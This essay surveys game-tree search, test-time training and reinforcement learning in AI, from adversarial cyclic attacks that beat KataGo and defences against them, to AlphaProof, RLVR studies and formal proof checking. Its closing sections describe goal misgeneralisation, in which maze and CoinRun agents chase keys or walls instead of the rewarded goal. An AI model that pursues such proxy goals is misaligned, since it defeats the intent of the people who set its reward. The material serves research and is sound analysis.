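The results support two different views. On the pessimistic view, the attacker has a lasting advantage because it needs to find only one kind of loop that KataGo mishandles. Go should also be an easy case for defenders, since the rules are fixed, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the program is already far stronger than any human.

Defending against a known attack takes little extra computation, which is one reason for optimism. Nine rounds of defence added only about 1% to the computation already used for KataGo. The two adversaries trained separately to test the defended network almost stopped winning at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary still won most of its games against the unprotected network at ten million. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program.

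Retraining could remove the weakness if the remaining errors are few enough to work through, or if KataGo eventually learns a rule that covers them all. Nine rounds are too few to tell, especially as several of the attacks were weak. But it is a bad sign that KataGo's progress against the narrow loop levelled off early and that the large loop took little compute to find. More rounds of the same kind would probably make attacks harder to find without eliminating them.

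Finding attacks is the slow part, so one remedy is to find them faster. Tseng and colleagues suggest latent adversarial training, which disturbs the network's internal activations during training instead of searching for whole games that make it fail. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for varied situations that a program handles badly, without training an adversary. Variety would help because an ordinary adversary stops exploring once it has one reliable attack. A version for Go would still need a way to recognise KataGo's mistakes, which is difficult when nobody knows the correct result of most positions.

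Another remedy is to change self-play, because both sides share the same blind spots. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) builds a population of strategies by repeatedly training a new one to beat a mixture of the existing ones. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, is trained with a different method that aims for a strategy no opponent can exploit. With either method, a program might encounter cyclic attacks during training and learn to stop them.

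Neither has been shown to work for Go at KataGo's level. PSRO would also be limited by compute, as the nine rounds were, because each new member of the population must learn its own way to beat the others. Tseng's team also suggests updating the network while attackers are still learning to beat it. None of the victims in their experiments learned from an adversary still in training.

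## Changing the network while it deliberates

In the experiments described so far, KataGo's network stayed fixed while it chose a move, however long the search ran. A program can instead keep training while it works on a problem, in a loop:

1. The search works on the problem with the current network.
2. The program takes positions that the search has reached, or easier versions of the problem, and works them through to a result.
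3. It trains the network on those results.
4. The search continues with the updated network.

AlphaZero runs a similar cycle during training to become good at the whole game, whereas here the network only has to become good at one problem and can forget the rest.

Unlike a longer search with a fixed network, training the network during the search lets a discovery in one part of the tree help in the others. Suppose 1,000 positions in a tree all need the same kind of reply, and the policy network gives it a prior of 0.001 each time. By the simplified formula given earlier, a search with a fixed network needs about 33,000 visits to each position before trying that reply, or 33 million in total. If training on the first few cases raises the prior to 0.05, each remaining position needs only a few dozen visits.

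The results in step 2 have to come from something more reliable than the network's own evaluations, such as the rules of a game or a program that checks proofs. Otherwise the training mostly repeats the network's errors.

### Proofs that must answer bad moves

*Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (Ti-Rong Wu, Guei et al., 2023) used this loop to prove results in 7-by-7 Killall-Go, a version of Go in which Black begins with two stones and must kill every white stone. White wins by making a single group live.

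To prove that White wins a position, a program must find a winning answer to every possible black move, then to every black move after that, and so on. Many of these black moves are absurd and rarely occur in self-play, so the network is often wrong about the positions they lead to. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding two meaningless stones to a position made networks like AlphaZero's evaluate it completely wrongly.

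A proof is incomplete until it covers every reply, so a low prior cannot cause a proof search to miss a strong one. A bad network can make the search very slow, but a finished proof is still correct.

The solver's network predicts, on a logarithmic scale, how many more positions the search must examine to prove the win, instead of predicting the winner. A manager program keeps the top of the tree and sends positions with low enough predictions to worker programs, which have a time limit. Meanwhile, a trainer plays games from positions the manager has recently reached and not yet solved. It produces a new network about every two minutes, and the manager and workers start using it immediately.

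Wu and colleagues tested this on 16 openings chosen with help from experts, including a top professional. Each solver ran on nine graphics processors.

| Solver | Positions searched | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 62.1 billion | 11.8 days |
| Network also trained on solved positions | 30.1 billion | 6.2 days |
| Network trained on games from unsolved positions | 13.5 billion | 2.8 days |
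| Both kinds of training | 14.3 billion | 3.0 days |

Practice on unsolved positions helped much more than examples of solved ones. Updating the network helped most on hard problems. One opening took the fixed network 39 hours and the updated one about six. On two of the easiest openings, the updated solver was slightly slower, because it had little time to learn and used one of the workers' processors for training.

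In one position from the 39-hour opening, the original policy network gave move A a prior of 0.416 and move B a prior of 0.133. The solver with the fixed network searched 1.48 billion nodes under A and 36 million under B. A's prior was only about three times B's, but A received about 41 times as many nodes, so the fixed network's estimates of how hard each move was to prove presumably favoured A as well. The solver that updated its network also started with A, but the updated network soon favoured B, which was easier to prove. This solver needed 136 million nodes for the whole position, about a twelfth as many as the solver with the fixed network.

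The manager and workers also need to use the same network. When Wu and colleagues updated only the workers, one opening took 15 hours. It took about five hours with the fixed network and less than one when they updated both.

A proof of this kind takes a lot of computation even on a tiny board. Neither solver could solve some other three-move openings within a day. In 2025, *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* still described the method as the state of the art for this game. As of 2023, the largest board on which anyone had solved ordinary Go was 5 by 6, with no published progress in 14 years. KataGo therefore cannot replace its search with a proof on a full-size board.

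### How AlphaProof trains on one theorem

Mathematics has a similar requirement, because one missing step invalidates a proof. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

In *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, Chen and Jiang (2026) explain how the program adapts AlphaZero's method. A position is the list of statements still to prove, together with the facts available for proving them. A move is a proof step written in Lean. The policy network suggests steps, the value network estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search combines the two. When a step splits a statement into several parts, all of them need proofs, so the search works first on the part that looks hardest.

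For AlphaProof's general training, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is usually still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean can check the attempt.

AlphaProof has little to learn from a very hard theorem, because every attempt fails. Its test-time reinforcement learning therefore has a language model write variants of the theorem. Rute (2024) reports an interview in which DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave examples such as proving a statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit. Other variants generalise the theorem, drop a condition or carry the idea over to a different mathematical structure.

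AlphaProof then trains on the theorem and its variants together, starting from its general network. It can solve some of the easier variants at first, and each proof that Lean accepts becomes training data. The improved network solves harder variants and may eventually prove the original theorem. Hubert and colleagues put the number of variants in the millions.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and their combined score matched a silver medallist's. According to Google DeepMind (2024), people first translated the problems into Lean by hand. The programs solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others.

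Chen and Jiang write that the extra training often finds strategies that the general program misses even after days of searching. They say it takes several TPU-days per problem (a TPU is a Google chip for AI), on top of tens of thousands for the general training. The Olympiad result alone cannot show how much the updates contributed, because a program that runs for three days also has more time to search.

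A more capable general model can make this special training unnecessary. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran AlphaProof's tree search by itself on nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved none of them, while a simple agent that used a newer language model with fixed weights, and revised its proofs in response to Lean's error messages, solved all nine. The comparison somewhat favoured the agent, because these were the nine problems, out of 353, that a more elaborate agent with the same language model had already solved. It also does not show whether AlphaProof would have solved any of them with test-time training.

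### What the checker cannot check

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the Lean statement means what the mathematician intended. In two of the Erdős problems, the agent found proofs for one meaning of "density". People then corrected the statements to use another meaning, and the agent solved those versions too. For a separate set of conjectures about number sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues had the agent first prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms.

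The program also needs a complete statement before it can start. Four of the 2024 Olympiad problems required an answer as well as a proof, for example all functions with some property. According to a passage from the AlphaProof paper, quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, begun by Wieser (2025), another language model proposed hundreds of candidate answers for these problems, and the right answer was among them every time.

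Within those limits, the checker is very useful because it does not share the network's errors. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that failed attempts often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved step, or relied on theorems the language model had made up. Lean does not count such a proof as complete, however convincing it looks.

Some methods train at the time of use without any such check. In the version that *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses as its baseline, a language model answers a problem 64 times, and a vote among the answers decides which one to treat as correct. The model then trains on 32 of the responses. This can work well if the model's mistakes differ from one another, because a wrong answer then rarely wins the vote. But if the model makes the same mistake most of the time, that mistake wins the vote and training reinforces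 it.

### KataGo and the hardest Go problem

KataGo's training on Igo Hatsuyoron 120 used a signal more reliable than a vote but less reliable than Lean. Many players consider this Go problem, from a Japanese collection of 1713, the hardest ever composed. Its large fights depend on single liberties, and an early choice can matter 100 moves later. Earlier programs, including KataGo before this training, missed many of the key moves.

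According to Jane Street, KataGo trained on the problem for a week on 28 graphics processors, starting from the network that had just finished a 19-day general run. About a sixth of the special games began from the problem's first position. The rest began from positions in human solutions and in lines that KataGo had come to prefer. The positions were not labeled with the moves people thought best. Before each game, the program adjusted the points White received as compensation until it evaluated the position as even, so a one-point mistake could decide the result.

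KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found, though it found one of the strangest only in the last few days. It also suggested three new moves. The best previously known line gave Black a three-point win, but KataGo now estimated that White would win by one or two points. It still misjudged some lines badly, and in others it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move.

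In a later project, KataGo trained on the problem for 11 months. According to *Igo Hatsuyôron 120*, a website about the problem, KataGo took less than four months to find its preferred line, which lasts 205 moves and ends with White winning by one point. The line then stayed the same for seven more months, although the people running the training tried several ways to make KataGo explore alternatives. According to the website, the result is "quite solid", but KataGo may have overlooked a crucial move.

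That caution is reasonable because KataGo plays both sides, and both can miss the same refutation however often it repeats the game. *KataGo Opening Books* reports similar stability in a very large stored search of openings, where KataGo's evaluation of the main lines hardly changed as the search grew 50-fold. KataGo may have been right from the start, but a blind spot shared by both sides would also keep the evaluation stable.

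The choice of starting positions may have mattered as much as the extra training. Jane Street leaves open whether KataGo would have got stuck if every special game had begun from the problem's first position. The human solutions exposed it to lines it might otherwise not have tried for a long time.

### A team of different players

A program can also use several differently trained players instead of updating one network. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of AlphaZero players to play chess in different styles. The players share one network, and an extra input selects among them.

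One player trains only to win. The others also get a bonus for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. The bonus has the weight

1 − (d/ℓ)³

where d measures how much the two players' typical piece placements differ and ℓ is the difference the researchers want. When the players are too alike, the bonus pushes them apart. It disappears when d equals ℓ, and beyond that it pulls them back together, which keeps them from playing badly just to be different.

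Zahavy and colleagues tested the team on five sets of puzzles that people can often solve but that are difficult for chess programs. The team solved more of them than AlphaZero did. One score counts a puzzle as solved if any player finds the answer. This shows the range of solutions the team can find, but it requires knowing the right answer, and in a real game the program has to choose between the players' moves without it. The team's best player was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, and choosing among the players raised the advantage to 50 points, an expected score of about 57%. Giving each player a full search multiplies the computation by the number of players.

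A team helps only if at least one member finds what the others miss. Each of these players also searches as if its opponent were a copy of itself, so it can overlook the same reply both when choosing its own moves and when predicting its opponent's. Training the players separately does not guarantee useful differences. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo share KataGo's weakness, so a team of such programs would probably all have rated the loop as safe.

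### Noticing that a position needs more work

These methods take too much computation to use on every move, so a system needs a way to detect which cases require them. In mathematics this is easy, because AlphaProof has not solved a problem until Lean accepts its proof, however confident its network is. The Killall-Go solver has a similar safeguard. If its network wrongly predicts that a position will be easy to solve, the worker runs out of time and reports a failure, and the manager breaks the position into smaller ones.

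A game-playing search gives no such sign of failure, because it always returns a move. Against the cyclic adversary, KataGo's estimate of its winning chance usually stayed very high until it was too late, so a rule that started extra training whenever the game looked close would not have helped. With Igo Hatsuyoron 120, by contrast, people already knew that the programs were failing.

Unstable evaluations, like the swings before the capture in one of those games, might occasionally give some warning. Disagreement between members of a team could too, unless they all make the same mistake.

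Even with a warning, the program would need useful practice. If it chose practice positions through its own search, the prior would influence the choice, and the program could again miss the moves that capture the loop. Self-play from boards that already contained loops helped KataGo against the original adversary, so starting self-play from the current position might work better. The training would still have to work within the time available for a move, whereas the first training on Igo Hatsuyoron 120 took a week.

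A program could randomly choose some positions for extra training to avoid relying on its own confidence. But large loops whose safety is in doubt are so rare that nearly all of the extra training would go to positions without one.

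## When a language model checks its own first answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its network gives every possible next token a probability, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. So the network is a policy network whose moves are tokens. Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write a long chain of steps before answering. These steps often include checking a first idea and starting again. Unlike AlphaProof, which can train on a problem while working on it, most reasoning models keep their network fixed during use, so the same network produces the first answer and checks it.

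### How far the comparison with game search holds

KataGo's search keeps visit counts, so it eventually tries every move with a prior above zero. A chain of reasoning usually has no such counts. A reasoning model may write that it will try another approach, but the network's probabilities determine which one, and the model can return to the same idea several times.

KataGo's search also has exact rules that exclude illegal moves, but nothing prevents a language model from writing an invalid step in ordinary text. If the model then writes that the argument is sound, that judgment also comes from the network, much like a leaf evaluation in KataGo's search.

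A language model can also state a general principle, run code or consult an outside source, none of which KataGo's search can do. The computer that runs the code doesn't share the network's errors. KataGo may count some of a loop's liberties twice, but a few lines of code can count each one once, however large the loop is. The parity rule for Nim, which Zhou and Riis's networks failed to learn with seven heaps, takes about one line of code.

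But the network still has to propose the check. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% while the adversary surrounded its loop, and an equally confident language model might not run the program. Studies of adversarial attacks on language models have found that more thinking time often makes a model more resistant, though not to every attack.

### Many attempts and shared errors

Suppose a solution depends on a step that the model finds with probability p in each attempt. The chance that k independent attempts find it at least once is

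1 − (1 − p)^k

| Probability per attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | nearly 100% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 92% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 23% | about 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 2.5% | about 30,000 |

With repeated sampling, a language model needs about ten times as many attempts to produce a step that is ten times less likely. Under KataGo's selection rule, a move with a prior ten times smaller takes a hundred times longer to get its first visit. A low prior therefore delays repeated sampling less, although each attempt can take thousands of tokens and a visit takes only one pass through the network.

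The chance of completing a chain of steps is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, an attempt succeeds about 0.5% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this a "Multiplicative Barrier" and argues that training can let a model solve new problems just by making familiar steps more reliable.

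The formula overestimates the benefit of repeated attempts when those attempts share an error. If a model averages 10% on a test with one attempt per problem, p might be 0.1 for every problem, in which case 50 attempts at each would solve 99.5% of them. But p could instead be 0.5 for a fifth of the problems and zero for the rest, because the model makes the same error on them every time. Then 50 attempts would solve only 20% of the problems, and more attempts would not help. In general, the expected share solved after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the problems, which is never higher than the formula's value for the average p.

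Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the attempts. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A hundred attempts will almost certainly include the right answer, but the most common answer among them will be right only about 1% of the time, and even less often with more attempts.

### Does reinforcement learning widen what a model can solve?

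Much of the training behind reasoning models uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. As in self-play, the model learns from its own output, so training could only reinforce what it already does.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving each model many attempts at every problem. The base models were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the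 problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Results were similar for coding and visual reasoning.

In another of their experiments, training raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Distillation from a stronger model had a different effect. A Qwen model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

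The base models' late successes were mostly not lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the base model could solve, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25.

The number of problems a model appears able to solve also depends on how the program samples tokens. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which in a choice between two tokens turns a probability of 0.01 into about 0.0005. They also kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, so the model can never choose a token outside that group, however many attempts it makes. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, the results improved only slightly, so reduced variety was not the whole explanation.

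According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), ProRL's developers at Nvidia argued that earlier studies had stopped training after only a few hundred steps, too soon for models to acquire new kinds of reasoning. Their method trains models for thousands of steps on a wide range of tasks, and they reported that the trained models solved problems the base model had failed despite extensive sampling.

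*The Invisible Leash?* (Fang Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), whose team includes some of ProRL's developers, tested ProRL with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 problems that its base model did not, but failed 175 that the base model solved. On hard graph-colouring problems, ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, and both solved everything within 2,048 attempts. In a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but after 1,024 attempts the base model was ahead, with 40% to ProRL's 30%. ProRL kept its lead on three other tasks up to the largest number of attempts tested.

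With this kind of training, a model learns little from a problem it almost never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that GRPO, a widely used method, scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the average for that problem. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing. When the chance of solving the problem on each attempt is p = 0.001, all eight attempts in a group of eight fail 99.2% of the time.

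More attempts per problem should therefore help. With 512 attempts and the same p, about 40% of groups contain a success. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *BroRL* that ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps, but raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512 made it improve again. Their analysis suggests that larger groups also make training less likely to suppress correct answers it did not sample.

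### The evidence from 2026

Several 2026 studies again found that training mostly makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small Qwen model's most likely answer was wrong on 29 grade-school problems before training and right after it. The base model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that, within 64 attempts, a base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19. The developers canceled a longer training run because of this result, although they had not tested ProRL's method.

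Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that gains and losses happen together. Some problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, its average single-attempt score on two tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its score with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

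Chen and colleagues blame training on problems the model can already solve. If it succeeds once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256, so further training on that problem only concentrates its probabilities. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, the score with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. (Their method penalises failed attempts directly, so it can learn from a group with no successes.)

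The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add new solutions comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). They trained a small network from scratch to replace strings of symbols with shorter ones in an artificial language, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The usual step-by-step solution to a hard problem was too long for the space the network had to write in. On the two hardest levels, the network solved none of 32 problems within 1,024 attempts before reinforcement learning, but could solve such problems within 16 attempts afterward.

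The trained network had learned to combine several familiar steps into one. The effect also appeared in Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on problems about simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four levels of difficulty within 16 attempts. Before, it had rarely solved any of them within 1,024 attempts. It also used one shortcut that its training had never demonstrated or required, and did so correctly in seven of nine cases.

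This is good evidence for new procedures, but the problems were hard partly because answer length was limited. The original network might have solved more of them with longer answers. The initial training data also mattered. Networks that had rarely seen several simplifying steps in a row did not reliably learn the shortcuts.

Cai and colleagues got larger gains by adding help from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, it wrote solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the smaller model could solve, and reinforcement learning followed. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The stronger model supplied ideas that the smaller one had failed to find, as Wu did for KataGo with positions from the flying dagger.

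These studies suggest that standard reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and loses some rare ones. It can also assemble new procedures from familiar parts if training includes problems at the edge of the model's ability. KataGo started from random play and learned from its own searches, so a system that learns from its own output can move far beyond its starting point. The models in these studies had at most 32 billion parameters, and the balance between reinforcing old solutions and building new ones may be different in the strongest current systems.

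### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

A model may be able to correct an error and still not do it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by giving 14 language models without long reasoning the same error in two places. In one version, the error was in the user's message, for example that 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, it was in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continued. Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school problems and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had actually made.

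Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The average blind spot was 64.5%. If a model with a blind spot of this size recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message, it recovers from only about 28% of the same errors in its own answer. Claude Sonnet 4, a more capable model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

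Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The table compares this with the reasoning versions of three models.

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (reasoning version: R1) | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |

Tsui traces the problem to training data. Common collections of example answers contain almost no cases where the writer makes a mistake and then corrects it, whereas text from reasoning models contains many. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models either had a small blind spot or corrected their own answers more often than the user's.

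The model could often correct these errors because they came from outside it. When Tsui showed models their own errors as if the user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors a model knows enough to correct. The model may make many of the other errors again when it checks.

The two ways self-checking fails resemble those in game search. Prompting a model to look again can help if it never reread its answer, much as a search can neglect a good move. But if the model rereads a wrong answer and still evaluates it as correct, the evaluation is at fault, and the model needs information from another source.

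### Familiar problems with changed instructions

A model can also go wrong by answering a more familiar question than the one it received. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) changed a well-known type of puzzle so that its parts overlapped and simply adding them no longer gave the right answer. Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 solved none of the altered puzzles. In an analysis of one model's errors, 95.9% came from using the method for the original puzzle.

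Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models that could follow an unusual instruction but replaced it with a familiar pattern. In a simple card-guessing problem, for example, they assumed a more complicated set-up with two cards. After such a substitution, the model's later steps may correctly check the solution to the wrong problem. Repeated attempts don't help much if nearly all begin with the same substitution. Both studies used older models, and current ones may make these mistakes less often.

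### When a learned verifier guides the search

A separate network, called a verifier, can score the model's solutions, either step by step or once they are complete, and the program can keep only the best. This makes the system more like AlphaZero, with the verifier acting as the value network.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared this method with plain repeated sampling. It tested two verifiers, one that predicts whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer and one that scores individual steps. With few samples, search with either verifier did better than repeated sampling. This advantage disappeared as the number of samples grew towards 16, and considering more candidates at each step either did not help or made results worse. The decline was greatest on difficult problems and on problems unlike the training problems, where search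 would be most useful.

A verifier can discard a correct partial solution that repeated sampling would have continued, and it can accept wrong answers. Suppose 1% of a model's solutions are right, and the verifier accepts all of those but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, it accepts 10 right ones and about 50 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the accepted solutions are right. Sampling 10,000 solutions doesn't change that proportion. Choosing the highest-scoring solution can be even worse, because a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier badly overrates. MuZero's search has the same problem with lines of play that its learned model overrates.

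### What a reliable checker contributes

If a checker never accepts a wrong solution, every solution it accepts is right, even when right solutions are rare. More attempts can then only improve the chance of success. In mathematics, programs such as Lean provide this kind of check, and in 2026 language models used them to settle some of the most famous open problems.

In November, Claude, Anthropic's language model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the Lean version has 17.4 million lines and that six checkers accepted it.

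In December, Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator (a type of transformation) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space with a countable basis must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero. The answer is no, because the proof constructs an operator that has no such subspace. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, reports that the proof takes five pages and passed a machine check.

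These results are strong evidence that a model can do much more than repeat its first impressions. The networks had no earlier proof to copy and had to find every necessary step themselves. The studies of small models measured separate attempts of limited length, so they provide little evidence about what a system can do when it works on one problem for a long time with reliable feedback.

The checker is useful partly because it can test steps one at a time. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. The chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is about 1 in 10⁴⁶. If the checker tests each step immediately and the model retries after each failure, the model needs about 1,111 attempts at individual steps. Real proofs are harder, since a valid step can still fail to bring the proof closer to completion. *A famous 129-page proof became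 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked version, 13 million lines long, of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had been known since the 1990s. Immediate checks help explain how Claude could do this.

A checker cannot supply a step that the network never proposes. The formal statement can also be wrong, as it was in two of the Erdős problems. Novaknown reports that in about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, the formal statement was not the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore traced every definition in the Lean statement and confirmed that it matched the original question. The audit also rebuilt the proof separately and ran it through three checkers.

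Most questions outside mathematics have no checker this complete. Software tests cover only the cases their writers included, and an outside source may contain the same error as the model's training data. Reinforcement learning usually checks only the final answer, which can let bad reasoning through. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw this when they trained a network to copy its own successful attempts. Some attempts contained invalid steps but still ended with the right symbol, and the network learned the invalid steps along with the useful ones.

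## Can deliberation recover what an action was for?

Because training seldom records why an action helped, an action that began as a means to something can become a habit and outlast its purpose. A driver who has avoided roadworks for years may keep taking the longer route after the road reopens. The longer route has lost its means-ends link, the connection between an action and the goal that made it worth taking. A driver who stops to think about the destination and the time each road takes will drop the habit easily. A trained program has test-time deliberation (search or step-by-step reasoning done when it is in use), but this restores the link only under certain conditions:

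1. The program represents the end somewhere outside the habit, for example in the rules of a game or in a written instruction.
2. It considers an alternative to the habitual action.
3. It scores the outcomes of both actions by the end itself.

The driver meets all three. A program that fails even one of them can deliberate for a long time and still take the longer route.

### A spare key and a chest

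Suppose a mouse in a maze already holds one key. The only chest is 8 steps away, and opening it gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. A second key, which would be useless, is 2 steps away in the opposite direction, so fetching it first makes the trip 12 steps long. The program discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so the direct route is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.430 and the detour 0.9¹² = 0.282.

Suppose also that the program trained in mazes full of chests, where every key opened one. If the mouse usually reached the next chest about 11 steps after picking up a key, the value network would have learned to add about 0.3 for each key in hand. That estimate would be good in those mazes but wrong for a key with no chest to open.

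| How the program chooses | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step search with a learned score of 0.3 per key held | 0.197 | 0.394 | Detour |
| Full search on the true reward | 0.430 | 0.282 | Direct route |
| Full search, with picking up the key also counted as 0.3 of reward | 0.430 | 0.525 | Detour |

The four-step search stops well before the mouse reaches the chest. By then the mouse has either covered half the distance or fetched the spare key and returned to where it started. The learned score counts only keys, so it gives these positions 0.3 and 0.6, or 0.197 and 0.394 after discounting. The search considers both routes but compares them by the wrong measure. The correct scores before discounting are 0.656 and 0.430, and with those even a four-step search would send the mouse straight to the chest.

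A longer search also corrects the mistake. At seven steps, the program still selects the detour. At eight, the direct route reaches the chest and earns the true reward, worth 0.430, while the detour still depends on the learned score and comes to 0.258.

In the last row of the table, the program treats picking up a key as a reward in itself. The mouse gets the key on step 2, which adds 0.3 · 0.9² = 0.243 to the 0.282 from the chest. Even a perfect search now chooses the detour, so more computation doesn't help. Any reward above about 0.183 for the key has the same effect. The program no longer has any record that keys were for opening chests, so deliberation cannot recover their purpose.

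The program could also miss the direct route because its search never tries it, which can happen when an action has a tiny prior. The true reward at the end of that route has no effect until the search tries it.

In all these cases the mouse fetches a useless key, and running a longer search can help find the cause. If the mouse then changes its route, the program already had the right goal but was searching too little or scoring positions badly. If the mouse still takes the detour, the goal may be wrong, or the search may still be too short.

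### When a program pursues the means

The example simplifies an experiment that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network to guide a mouse through mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while keys alone earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The mouse still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it headed for the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying, and spent the rest of the game trying to reach them.

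Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a program remains competent in unfamiliar conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one rewarded in training. To distinguish this from a loss of ability, they compare the average probability of the program's path under agents that each pursue some goal with its average probability under policies that have no goal. If the path is more probable under the agents but earns little reward, it counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a policy that walked to the goal's old location, and 7% to a policy that got stuck when it started from a new square.

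The mouse chose its moves without any search, so the experiment does not show whether deliberation would have helped. Another of the paper's games, CoinRun, gives some indication. Its character runs through obstacles to a coin, which in training always lay against a wall at the right-hand end. When the team moved the coin, the character generally ignored it and ran to the end. The value network had also learned a wrong goal, but a different one. It scored positions beside the wall highest, and a coin in view made no noticeable difference to its scores. When the team made the wall passable, the character ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the value network gave higher scores to staying beside it.

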